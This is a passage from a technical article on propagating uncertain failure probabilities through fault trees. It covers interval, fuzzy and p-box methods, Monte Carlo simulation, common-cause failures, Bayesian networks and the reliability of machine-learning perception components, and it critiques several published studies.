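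Jacob and colleagues tested this on an aircraft's rudder control system. Their model has three primary computers, a secondary one and an emergency backup, and some of its variables describe states that aren't failures. Several leaves had wide probability ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.4 for an active failure of the secondary computer. The exact range for loss of the rudder was 0.0068 to 0.0275. From the same inputs, direct interval arithmetic gave 0.0053 to 0.0357, which is 47% wider.

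### A boiler that runs low on water

A recent application shows how hard it can be to tell a better calculation from a merely narrower result. Belkacem, Lounis and colleagues, in *An Imprecise Fault Tree Approach to Quantifying Reliability Bounds*, study a boiler at a liquefied petroleum gas plant where inspectors had found white deposits on the water tubes. The top event is a low water level, which concentrates salts and promotes corrosion. The tree has 25 leaves, including sensors, valves, pumps and compressors. Most of them have ranges for both the failure rate and the repair rate. The results are for 12,960 hours, or about 18 months, after the last inspection:

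| Method | Probability of low water |
|---|---|
| Point estimates | 0.0425 |
| Intervals | 0.0021 to 0.23 |
| Affine arithmetic | 0.0058 to 0.18 |

Affine arithmetic is designed to handle repeated quantities. It writes each uncertain quantity as a midpoint plus a multiple of a noise variable between −1 and 1. Two appearances of the same quantity share a noise variable, so *x* − *x* equals zero. Belkacem and colleagues report that it gives a range 22.7% narrower than the interval result, whose extra width they attribute to repeated quantities.

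That explanation does not fit this tree. Each leaf appears once, there is no negation, and the interval formulas for the leaves already combine the correct ends of the rate intervals, so repeated quantities add no width. The affine range is narrower partly because it excludes values that the inputs allow. The method replaces each curved formula with a straight line through the midpoint, which fits poorly when a rate varies by a factor of several hundred. With the highest failure rate and the slowest repairs listed for the pumps, a pump fails to start with a probability of 0.020, but the affine upper bound is 0.00015. For some other leaves, the lower bound came out negative and the team reset it to zero.

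An error in the interval result seems to explain more of the difference. The air supply fails only if two compressors fail, and their upper bounds are 0.020 and 0.038. The listed upper bound of 0.042 for the air supply is too high, because the output of an AND gate cannot be more likely than either of its inputs. Multiplying the two compressor bounds gives 0.0008, which lowers the upper bound for the top event from 0.23 to about 0.20. This reduction is more than half of the reported narrowing.

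Even after this correction, the upper bound is almost a hundred times the lower one. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from the water-level sensor, whose failure probability is between 0.0018 and 0.163. If engineers could confirm the sensor's point estimate of 0.037, the range for the boiler would shrink to between 0.037 and 0.076, a far greater reduction than a different kind of arithmetic would give.

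### Turning a limit into a budget

Sherry and colleagues also run the calculation downwards, to find the risk budget of a function that nobody has built yet. For an AND gate with inputs A, B and C, the product of the three probabilities must not exceed the limit on the output. The highest value of A that can satisfy this goes with the lowest values of B and C. The same reasoning applies to an OR gate:

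$$\text{AND: } A_{\max} = \frac{P_{\max}}{B_{\min}\,C_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{OR: } A_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1-P_{\max}}{(1-B_{\min})(1-C_{\min})}$$

The lower bound on A comes from the same formulas with the lower bound on the output and the *highest* values of B and C.

In an example from Sherry and colleagues, the top event of an AND gate must have a probability of at most 0.01. B is between 0.3 and 0.4, C is between 0.1 and 0.2, and A is unknown. The formula gives 0.01/(0.3 × 0.1), so A can be anything from 0 to 0.333. They present this as the range A must stay within to meet the limit.

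As a requirement, it would be unsafe. If A is 0.333, the top event meets its limit only when B and C are both at their lower bounds. If both are at their upper bounds, its probability is 0.333 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.027, almost three times the limit. The figure of 0.333 is a *possible* budget, because above it no allowed values of B and C could meet the limit. A *guaranteed* budget has to work for all of them, so it uses their upper bounds:

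$$A \le \frac{0.01}{0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.125$$

If A is between 0.125 and 0.333, compliance depends on B and C. For example, a supplier who can achieve only 0.2 for A needs the product of B and C to be at most 0.05. The gap also helps analysts decide what to test. Reducing the upper bound of C from 0.2 to 0.1 would double the guaranteed budget to 0.25, while reducing the upper bound of B from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise it only to 0.167.

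The possible range is the right one for diagnosis, where the analyst wants every value of A that is consistent with the evidence. Suppose the system is in service and its records put the probability of the top event between 0.02 and 0.025. A must then be between 0.02/0.08 = 0.25 and 0.025/0.03 = 0.83. A designer setting a requirement instead wants only the values of A that are safe in every case the evidence allows.

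For the flight-control tree, assume a limit of 0.02 per hour on the loss of control. With point estimates for the other leaves, the monitoring module's budget is

$$m \le 1 - \frac{1-0.02}{(1-0.003)(1-0.0000175)} \approx 0.017$$

The module's point estimate of 0.015 is within this budget, but its posterior mean of 0.0175 is slightly over. The 200-hour test is too short to determine whether the module meets the budget.

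If the other three leaves have their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges instead, the possible budget is 0.0178 and the guaranteed budget is 0.0157. These are much closer than the two budgets in the AND-gate example. Under an OR gate, the budget is approximately the limit minus the other leaves' probabilities, so uncertainty about a small leaf changes it only a little. Under an AND gate, the budget is the limit divided by the other probabilities, so doubling one of them halves the budget.

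If the limit were 0.002, the formula would give the monitoring module a negative budget, because actuation alone fails with a probability of 0.003. No monitoring module could make that design acceptable. With the limit at 0.02 and point estimates elsewhere, the budget for the backup controller is above 1, so the limit imposes no requirement on the backup.

When several leaves are unknown, their budgets depend on each other. If neither actuation nor the module has an estimate, either could use almost the whole 0.02, but if both did, the top event would have a probability of about 0.04, so someone has to divide the allowance between them. Fraunhofer IESE (2010), a German software engineering institute, separates the problem of finding a division that meets the goal from that of finding the most efficient one. The British regulators addressed only the first when they gave a hundred failure conditions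 equal shares. In the flight-control tree, equal shares would be about 0.01 each. Actuation needs only 0.003, so most of its share would go unused while the module had to meet an unnecessarily strict target. A learned component can receive a budget in the same way, but it is harder to show that it stays within that budget.

### Probability boxes

Experts often know more about a quantity than its range but less than its full distribution. A probability box, or p-box, can represent this partial knowledge. For every value *x*, it gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the quantity is at most *x*. Plotted against *x*, these bounds form two rising curves, and the p-box allows any distribution whose cumulative curve lies between them. The box reduces to an ordinary distribution when the two curves coincide, and to an interval when each curve is a single step from 0 to 1.

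Suppose an expert is certain that a leaf's failure probability is below 0.01 and 95% sure that it is below 0.001. An interval can record only the first statement, while the p-box includes both. The p-box's highest possible mean is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145, about a seventh of the interval's upper bound. Unlike the fitted prior for the contrast agent, the p-box adds nothing to the expert's claims.

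The confidence boxes described earlier have this form. For the primary controller, which failed once in 1,000 trials, the two edges are Beta(1, 1,000) and Beta(2, 999), so the confidence that its failure probability is below 0.003 is between 80% and 95%.

*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) shows how to pass p-boxes through a fault tree. It defines an AND gate and builds the other gates from it, since "A or B" is false only when A and B are both false. The AND gate's output never falls when an input rises, so the lower and upper curves can go through it separately, like the ends of an interval. For the two flight controllers, if everything is independent, the mean of the resulting p-box has the same bounds as the imprecise beta model gave with *s* = 1. The gates also accept a range for the correlation between failures, which matters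 when the analyst cannot justify assuming independence.

After several gates, the space between a p-box's two bounding curves usually includes distributions that no allowed combination of inputs could produce. The bounds remain safe, but an analyst should not treat every curve between them as possible.

### Fuzzy fault trees

Fuzzy fault trees describe each leaf with a set of nested intervals. A fuzzy number gives every candidate value a membership degree between 0 and 1, which expresses how far the analyst trusts that value. The cut at level α contains all values with a membership degree of at least α. For the usual shapes, such as a triangle, each cut is an interval that narrows as α increases.

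An expert might say that the monitoring module's failure probability is most plausibly 0.015, and certainly between 0.005 and 0.035. With a triangle for this leaf and point estimates for the others, the flight-control tree gives:

| Level α | Monitoring module | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 to 0.035 | 0.008 to 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 to 0.025 | 0.013 to 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

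Engineers have used fuzzy fault trees since the 1980s, often with approximations. The product of two triangular fuzzy numbers is not triangular, but many analysts approximate it as a triangle to keep the arithmetic simple. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) gives an example that multiplies a triangle from 1 to 3 with its peak at 2 by one from 3 to 6 with its peak at 4. At membership level 0.5, the correct product is 5.25 to 12.5, while a triangle with the same end points and peak gives 5.5 to 13. The error grows as an analyst multiplies more leaves.

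The 2024 method calculates the cuts gate by gate, so it works only for trees without shared leaves. The 2024 paper also gives a counterexample showing that fuzzy arithmetic on a binary decision diagram can give wrong answers. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang et al., 2025) removes the restriction on shared leaves by proving that each cut of the top event runs from its value with all leaves at the lower ends of their cuts to its value with all leaves at the upper ends. An analyst with *N* levels can therefore run any existing fault tree program 2*N* times with ordinary numbers, and the program handles shared leaves as usual.

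They tested both methods for speed. For trees without shared leaves, they randomly combined ten published trees of 10 to 50 nodes into much larger ones, because companies keep their own trees confidential. The gate-by-gate method took time proportional to the size of the tree, with the largest taking about one second. For trees with shared leaves, they used the model checker Storm on 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes. They gave each leaf a triangle reaching 20% either side of its original value and used ten levels, requiring 20 runs per tree. Each tree took less than three seconds.

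These results establish how much computation trees of that size require. A tree too hard for an ordinary program remains too hard for the fuzzy version, since the worst-case time for a binary decision diagram grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Dang and colleagues also leave open which method of representing uncertainty suits which situation.

Membership degrees are harder to interpret. They are not probabilities, and they combine differently. If ten leaves each have a value with membership 0.5, the combination of those values also has membership 0.5, whereas ten independent probabilities of 0.5 would multiply to about 0.001. In a fuzzy tree, ten simultaneous pessimistic values are therefore as plausible as one. This may be a sensible precaution if one overconfident expert supplied all the ranges, but it is too pessimistic if the errors are unrelated.

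Some analysts also convert each fuzzy number back into a single number before evaluating the tree. Dang and colleagues point out that this discards all information about uncertainty at the system level.

Validation is often weak as well. *Safety Assessment of Fuze Based on T-S Fuzzy Fault Tree* (2025) applies a fuzzy tree to a munition's fuze, the device that sets it off, and represents disagreement between experts by using a range for each end of every triangle. The paper treats the method as proven because its top-event result has the same order of magnitude as the classical calculation. The agreement suggests there is no gross error, but it is not evidence that the ranges have the right width.

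### When an interval is the better statement

An interval is preferable when a distribution would have to include information that nobody has. Suppose engineers know only that a leaf's probability is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². As with the uniform prior, the result of using a distribution depends on the choice of scale. A distribution uniform over the probability has a mean of 0.005, while one uniform over its logarithm has a mean of 0.0011.

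The effect is worse when there are many leaves. For example, if 20 leaves under an OR gate each have a probability between 0 and 0.001, interval analysis puts the top event's probability between 0 and about 0.02. If the analyst instead assigns an independent uniform distribution to every leaf, high and low values largely cancel, and the top event's probability has about a 95% chance of lying between 0.0075 and 0.0125. This narrower range comes entirely from the assumed distributions and their independence, because the analyst knew only the bounds.

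Intervals also suit contracts and early design reviews. A supplier can promise a maximum failure probability without describing a distribution, and under a guaranteed budget, meeting these maximums also bounds the system's failure probability. The design passes if the top event's whole probability range is below the limit and fails if the whole range is above it, regardless of which values in the range are more likely.

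When an interval contains the limit, its lack of likelihoods is a serious drawback. The flight-control range of 0.0076 to 0.039 includes the assumed limit of 0.02, so it doesn't show whether compliance is likely or very unlikely. The upper end requires every leaf to take its worst value at once, which may be very improbable in a large tree. Quantitative safety objectives apply to an average probability, and an interval only bounds that average.

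Test results also cannot narrow a bare interval. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a failure probability of 0.01 per hour is hard to believe, since the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 23,000. But that value is still possible, so it stays in the interval. To narrow the interval, the analyst has to use the likelihood of the test data, for example by updating a set of priors. An interval is therefore a good starting point for a leaf without data, but it becomes a poor description once engineers have tested the component for thousands of hours.

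## Carrying leaf uncertainty up to the top event

An interval for the top event does not show which of the values inside it are likely. If each leaf has a posterior distribution, the analyst can calculate a distribution for the top event and the probability that the system meets its limit. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which needs only the ordinary gate formulas and random numbers. Its results depend on which leaves the analyst treats as independent, and for redundant parts that choice can matter far more than the uncertainty about any single leaf.

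### Simulating the flight-control tree

Sherry and colleagues set out the simulation as a loop:

1. Draw a failure probability for every leaf at random from that leaf's posterior.
2. Calculate the top event's probability from these values with the usual AND and OR formulas.
3. Record the result and start again with new draws.

After thousands of repetitions, the recorded values approximate the distribution of the top event, and the analyst sorts them to read off percentiles.

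One pass through the flight-control tree might draw 0.0028 for actuation, 0.0110 for the monitoring module, 0.0400 for the backup controller and 0.0007 for the primary. The probability of losing control is then 0.0138. With the gamma posteriors from the four test records, the results settle at these values:

| Probability of losing control, per hour | |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.0180 |
| 5th percentile | 0.0085 |
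| Median | 0.0189 |
| Mean | 0.0205 |
| 95th percentile | 0.038 |

The mean is higher than the point estimate because the posteriors add half a failure to each record, which matters most for the module, with its three failures. Putting the leaf means into the tree gives the same mean of 0.0205 without a simulation, because each leaf appears once and the draws are independent, but it doesn't give the percentiles.

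The earlier risk budgets assumed a limit of 0.02 per hour. The mean is slightly above this limit, and about 45% of the draws exceed it. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is close to the interval analysis result of 0.0076 to 0.039.

Simulation also introduces random error. With 10,000 draws, the error in the 95th percentile is about 0.0003, and a million draws reduce it to about 0.00003. Only more test hours, not more draws, can narrow the distribution itself.

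The analyst can use the same draws to compare two designs. In each pass, the analyst evaluates the redundant design and the single-controller design with the same values for the parts they share, actuation and the primary controller. The single-controller design comes out safer in about 99.6% of the passes.

### Choosing the next test

A leaf's contribution to the spread of the top event's probability depends on how uncertain the leaf's own probability is and how strongly the top event's probability responds to it. Reliability engineers call this response the Birnbaum importance, and it is the slope of the straight line relating the two probabilities. Multiplying the slope by the standard deviation of the leaf's probability and squaring the product gives the leaf's approximate contribution to the variance of the top event's probability.

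| Leaf | Standard deviation | Slope | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuation | 0.0006 | 0.98 | 0.4% |
| Monitoring module | 0.0094 | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| Backup controller | 0.0215 | 0.0015 | 0.001% |
| Primary controller | 0.0012 | 0.026 | 0.001% |

The backup controller has the largest standard deviation in the tree, but it contributes almost nothing to the top event's uncertainty because its failure matters only when the primary has also failed. Ranking the leaves by their own coefficients of variation, the measure that Zare Noghabi and Shortle used, would put the two controllers first and lead engineers to test the wrong components.

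The analyst can also predict how much a test will reduce uncertainty. If a leaf has a gamma posterior based on *b* hours, another *t* hours of testing will on average multiply its variance by *b*/(*b* + *t*). Another 1,000 hours on the monitoring module would reduce the standard deviation of the top event from 0.0093 to about 0.0039. Spending those 1,000 hours on actuation, which already has 9,000, would leave it at 0.0093. These are averages, and a test with unexpectedly many failures can widen the distribution.

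The best test also depends on the decision. An engineer who only has to choose between the redundant design and the single controller does not need to test the module further, because its poor record is already enough to make that choice.

### Formulas instead of random draws

For small trees, there are exact alternatives to simulation. Song and Kim (2021), in *Mathematical Formulation and Analytic Solutions for Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, derive the density of a gate's output from the densities of its two inputs, *f* and *g*:

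$$\text{AND: } \int_t^1 \frac{1}{x}\, f(x)\, g\!\left(\frac{t}{x}\right) dx \qquad\qquad \text{OR: } \int_0^t \frac{1}{1-x}\, f(x)\, g\!\left(\frac{t-x}{1-x}\right) dx$$

Each integral sums over all pairs of input probabilities that produce the output probability *t*. The analyst applies the formulas gate by gate up the tree, usually with numerical integration.

Song and Kim tested them on a backup water supply for a nuclear plant's steam generator. The supply has a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump, either of which is enough. Each pump can fail to start or fail while running, so the tree has four leaves, whose distributions come from industry data. The results differed by less than 12.6% from those of a simulation with a million samples, which Song and Kim regard as the approximation.

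They also list methods that need less computation. One replaces each distribution with a set of discrete values. Another, the method of moments, calculates only the mean and variance of the top event's probability and fits a standard distribution to them. The method of moments works well for the flight-control tree. A gamma distribution with a mean of 0.0205 and a standard deviation of 0.0093 has a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.0079 to 0.038, close to the simulated range.

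Simulation remains the usual choice for large models because it is easy to apply. It also works when leaf probabilities are related, whereas Song and Kim's formulas assume independence.

### Identical parts share one draw

Suppose the designers replace the backup controller with a second copy of the primary. Both copies have the same unknown failure rate, with the posterior gamma(1.5, 1,000). In each pass of the simulation, the analyst must draw one value and use it for both. Drawing a separate value for each would give the copies different failure rates, although they are the same product.

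The error is always in the optimistic direction. With separate draws, the average probability that both fail in the same hour is the square of the mean. With one draw, it is the mean of the square, and for a gamma distribution of shape *a* the two are related by

$$\frac{E[\lambda^2]}{(E[\lambda])^2} = \frac{a(a+1)/b^2}{a^2/b^2} = 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

For a shape of 1.5, the ratio is 1.67, so the pair's probability is 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ rather than 2.25 × 10⁻⁶. Squaring the point estimate would give only 1 × 10⁻⁶. The correction is negligible for a part with a long record of failures, such as actuation, where the ratio is 1.04. It is largest where designers most want credit for redundancy. If the controller has never failed in testing, the shape is 0.5, and the ratio is 3 for two copies and 15 for three.

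Two copies with a common unknown failure rate can still fail independently. If the engineers knew the true rate, they could square it to get the probability that both copies fail. Enough testing makes the correction for not knowing the rate negligible.

### A sensor that serves both controllers

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several leaves fail together. In another example from Sherry and colleagues, the primary and backup flight controllers rely on the same sensor. The probabilities are large to make the arithmetic easy to follow: 0.1 for actuation, 0.2 for the monitoring module, 0.3 for the sensor, 0.4 for the primary controller and 0.5 for the backup controller.

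In the drawing of the tree, the sensor appears twice, once under each controller. An analyst who treats these as two independent leaves and works gate by gate gets

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times \left(1 - 0.58 \times 0.65\right) = 0.5514$$

where 0.58 and 0.65 are the probabilities of losing each controller through its own failure or a sensor failure. But there is only one sensor, and the minimal cut sets make this clear. They are the actuation failure, the module failure, the sensor failure, and the failure of both controllers together. No leaf appears in more than one of these sets, so their probabilities combine like independent inputs to an OR gate:

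$$1 - (1-0.1)(1-0.2)(1-0.3)(1-0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.5968$$

The difference is modest here only because every probability is large. For realistic sensors and controllers, the wrong calculation can give a result that is too low by a factor of tens, as in the earlier interval example with a shared sensor.

Sherry and colleagues describe the controllers as using "the same (or same type of)" sensor, but sharing one sensor is different from using two of the same type. Two separate sensors of one type share a failure rate, so the simulation should draw that rate once and use it for both. If their failures are otherwise independent, 0.5514 is the correct answer for the probabilities above. They fail together only if something else connects them, such as a design fault, a power supply or ice.

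Dang and colleagues call the independence of leaves a standard assumption and justify it by saying that the gates capture all dependencies. That is true only if the tree includes every shared cause. An analyst who suspects that some are missing needs to know how wrong the result could be.

### BMW's three-sensor vote

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In one of its examples, a car uses a voting system with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. An error in only one sensor therefore can't prevent necessary braking or cause unnecessary braking.

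In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. With a uniform prior, the mean miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the vote fails with probability

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011$$

Without looking inside the system, engineers would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues round this to a hundredfold saving in data. Using the Jeffreys prior instead would roughly halve the figure.

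Now suppose that nothing is known about whether the misses coincide. Each failure of the vote takes at least two misses, and the sensors together produce an average of 6/1002 misses per encounter. The vote can therefore fail in at most half that share of encounters:

$$P(\text{vote fails}) \le \frac{p_1 + p_2 + p_3}{2} = \frac{3}{1002} \approx 0.0030$$

This worst case is possible if the third sensor misses exactly when one of the others does and those two never miss together. If one sensor is much worse than the rest, the sum of the two smaller probabilities gives a tighter limit, but here the two limits are equal. If no two sensors ever miss together, the vote never fails. Its failure probability therefore ranges from 0 to 0.0030. At the upper end, which is about 270 times the probability for independent sensors, the vote misses three times as many pedestrians as the best sensor would on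 its own.

The original data can narrow this range. All three sensors faced the same 1,000 pedestrians, so the engineers can check the log for any pedestrian that two sensors missed. The first sensor missed nobody and the second missed one person, so this happened at most once. If it never happened, the engineers can treat the vote as a single device with no failures in 1,000 trials, which gives a mean failure probability of 0.001 without any assumption about dependence. Any estimate much lower than this relies on assuming that the sensors fail independently.

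Similar limits exist for ordinary gates. If two inputs have probabilities *a* and *b* and their dependence is unknown, the output probability is between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*) for an AND gate, and between max(*a*, *b*) and min(1, *a* + *b*) for an OR gate. With the point estimates in the flight-control tree, these limits give a top-event probability between 0.015 and 0.019. The range is narrow because two single failures account for nearly all the risk, so unknown dependence hardly matters. It becomes a serious problem when the safety case relies on several failures not happening at once.

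### Between independence and the worst case

Most redundant systems lie somewhere between these extremes. The beta-factor model, one of the dependent-failure models that Werling and colleagues mention, assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all the copies. Two parts with failure probability *p* then fail together with probability

$$\beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^2$$

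If *p* is 0.001 and β is 0.1, this is about 0.0001, a hundred times the value for independent parts. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so making the parts more reliable helps much less than separating them.

Werling and colleagues point out that such parameters are hard to estimate because failures are rare. If engineers have seen 20 failures and none was shared, the 95% upper limit on β is still 0.14.

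Machine learning makes it harder to defend the assumption that components fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize either handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs, then measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 is consistent with independence, and 1 means the networks always fail on the same images.

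| Training data | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. If each network fails with probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, both fail with probability ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². With separate training data, the letter networks were each wrong about 10% of the time, so by this formula both would be wrong on about 6.4% of the images, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks specifically to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

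These were simple networks with high error rates, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over directly to a combination of camera, lidar and radar. But even a much weaker correlation, 0.01 between each pair of sensors, could raise the failure probability of BMW's vote from 0.000011 to 0.000067.

Even a slight correlation between redundant networks also greatly increases the test data needed. In their most favorable scenario, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing directly that an automated car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labeled images, counting one image every ten meters because images taken closer together are nearly the same. Using two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million images, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

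Proving that the correlation is small enough to ignore takes roughly 3/*p* joint trials at 95% confidence for a system target of *p*, about as many as testing the whole system directly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many methods for reducing road tests and found none that could fully replace road tests. It is more promising to find out why parts fail together and model the cause.

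### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it, known as its parents. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete situation:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

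An analyst can convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each leaf becomes a variable without parents, and each gate becomes a variable whose failure probability is either zero or one, given the states of its inputs. For an AND gate, it is one when all the inputs have failed and zero otherwise. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalize fault trees. The converted network gives the same top-event probability as the tree. It becomes more useful when the analyst adds arrows for shared causes, or variables with more than two states.

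For example, suppose fog is present in 1% of encounters, and two sensors each miss a pedestrian 0.1% of the time in clear air and 10% of the time in fog. In any given weather, they fail independently. The overall miss probability of each sensor is 0.002, so an analyst who assumed independence would put the probability of a double miss at 0.000004. With fog as a parent of both sensors, the answer is

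$$0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0001$$

which is 25 times higher. Almost all the double misses happen in fog. The network also works in reverse. If the first sensor has just missed someone, the probability of fog rises from 1% to 50%, and the probability that the second sensor misses too rises from 0.2% to 5%.

Engineers must count failures separately for each condition to fill in such tables, which divides an already small number of failures into smaller groups. A network also cannot include a cause that nobody has identified.

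Bayesian networks are easy to confuse with Bayesian estimation of a leaf because both use Bayes' rule and the word "posterior". Estimation uses a test record to produce a distribution for an unknown failure rate. A network describes how events depend on each other, and every number in it can be a point estimate. In the fog example, the posterior of 50% is the probability of fog on one occasion, and it does not change the estimate of how often fog occurs. Analysts can combine the two methods by drawing the network's table entries from the posteriors that estimation produces.

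Werling and colleagues suggest fault trees for early development and Bayesian networks for detailed analysis, partly because the leaves of a fault tree have only two states. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. No component has failed outright, but the two effects occur together, which makes a collision more likely than separate estimates would suggest.

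One of their networks models an encounter with a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. It links the car's speed and the other vehicle's position to the three sensors' detection distances, impact speed and injury risk. The simulation samples each variable after the variables it depends on. With 100,000 samples, the estimated probability of an injury at or above the second of three severity levels was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This interval covers only the simulation's sampling error, not uncertainty about the sensors. At 0.02 encounters per hour, the injury rate was about ten times the whole risk budget.

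In the simulated cases, the car's own speed dominated the risk, and better control accuracy would have reduced it little. The example therefore limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The numbers are illustrative, but an analyst with only a top-event probability would not have found that speed mattered most.

### The numbers behind two driving studies

A Bayesian network can make a calculation look better founded than its inputs are. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) built a fault tree for autonomous vehicle collisions and converted it into a Bayesian network. The tree's 29 leaves range from camera failure and misclassified objects to bad weather and cyberattacks. Dai and Kantarci report that perception contributes most to collision risk, with 46.06 of 100 failures per billion hours.

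Dai and Kantarci took their total of 100 failures per billion hours from a target in the car safety standard ISO 26262. The target applies to random hardware failures, but they used it notionally for the whole system. They then divided the total among the leaves at random, so none of the failure rates came from vehicles. The tree and the network both gave a collision probability of 0.001 in 10,000 hours. This agreement shows that the conversion was correct, but the probability itself follows from the chosen total.

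The perception result follows largely from the structure of the tree. Eighteen of the leaves can each cause a collision alone, and their published rates add up to exactly 100. Eight of the 18 (44%) belong to perception, and they supply 46% of the total. If the analysts had described perception in less detail, with four such leaves instead of eight, it would have had 4 of 14, and random assignment of rates would have given it about 29% of the total on average. The study demonstrates a method for setting targets, and its ranking is not evidence about which parts of a car are dangerous.

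A second study in Dai's master's thesis, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), has a better basis. It examines failures to detect objects. Some of its inputs come from running PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, on KITTI, a public collection of road recordings. The rest come from literature and expert judgment. The Bayesian network also models more than the fault tree does. Weather and occlusion (one object hiding another) each have four states, and both have arrows to the failure to detect an existing object, so they act as shared causes.

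Dai then set the top event to "failed" and let the network calculate how likely each condition was:

| Condition | Before | Given a detection failure |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.5% | 58.7% |
| Adverse weather | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Sensor fusion limitation | 18.0% | 23.9% |
| Existing object not detected | 12.8% | 17.3% |

Occlusion and weather are high in the right-hand column mainly because they were already high in the left-hand one. Relative to their starting values, occlusion rises by 19% and weather by 21%, while the fusion limitation rises by 33%. The thesis concludes that occlusion and weather are the most significant contributors, but a condition may be present in most failures simply because it is common.

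The fault tree from which the network comes also treats occlusion as sufficient to cause a detection failure. Because occlusion has a probability of 49.5%, the tree would put the probability of detection failure at 49.5% or higher. Partial occlusion makes an object harder to detect but doesn't make a miss certain. A network can represent this by assigning a miss a probability between 0 and 1 when the object is occluded, whereas the tree's gate requires a probability of 1.

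### Correlation and cause

Even accurate tables can mislead an engineer who wants to know what to change. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* compares fault trees with networks whose arrows run from cause to effect. Both of its examples use invented data.

In the simpler example, weather affects both the brightness of camera images and the software's ability to detect objects. Correlation alone favors brightening every image, because the software misses only 4.8% of objects in bright images, compared with 5.5% overall. But bright images are mostly taken in sunshine, when detection is easier anyway. If an engineer could make every image bright without changing the weather, the tables imply that the miss rate would rise to 5.9%. Making every image moderately bright would lower it to 5.1%. The paper also models imperfect image processing, in which case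 the plan based on correlation raises the miss rate to 5.66%, while the plan based on causes lowers it to 5.39%.

In the larger example, the car combines results from two sensors. Small or occluded objects impair one sensor, while dense traffic and distance impair the other. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the network, dense traffic also causes occlusion and so affects both sensors. This dependence moves occlusion from third of four by Birnbaum importance in the tree to first in the network.

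Occlusion's first place is also partly misleading, because occluded objects tend to be in dense traffic, which impairs the second sensor as well. Comparing unoccluded objects with all objects suggests that eliminating occlusion would divide the miss rate by 2.5, but the factor is 2.0 when the calculation changes occlusion and leaves traffic unchanged. The two calculations would agree if the fault tree's leaves were independent.

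The shared cause has much less effect on the total risk in this example. Based on the published tables, the probability that both sensors miss an object is 0.000193, compared with 0.000183 if their misses were independent, a difference of 6%. The difference is small because traffic strongly affects the second sensor but only slightly affects the first. Engineers therefore have to measure the conditional probabilities on the real system to find the size of the error in a fault tree that omits a dependence, because an arrow between two parts of a diagram reveals little about it.

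## What a failure probability means for a machine-learning component

So far every leaf has had a failure probability, even if nobody knew its value. Many aviation engineers would dispute that a learned component has one. A valve corrodes or wears out and fails at an unpredictable moment, but a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. If it misses a runway sign in one image, it will miss the sign in that image every time.

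Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, raise this objection against failure rates for software of any kind. Software does not corrode or fatigue, so in their view its reliability is either 1 or 0. They point to DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which warns that developing software to a given level of rigor does not imply a failure rate for it. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as code structure, because such methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

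### Random inputs to a fixed model

The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set it out for a deterministic program. The program is either right or wrong on each possible input, and this never changes. But inputs arrive according to a probability distribution, the operational profile. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from this profile is one that the program gets wrong. Pai applies the same definition to a trained model *f*:

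$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y(x)]\,\Pr(x)$$

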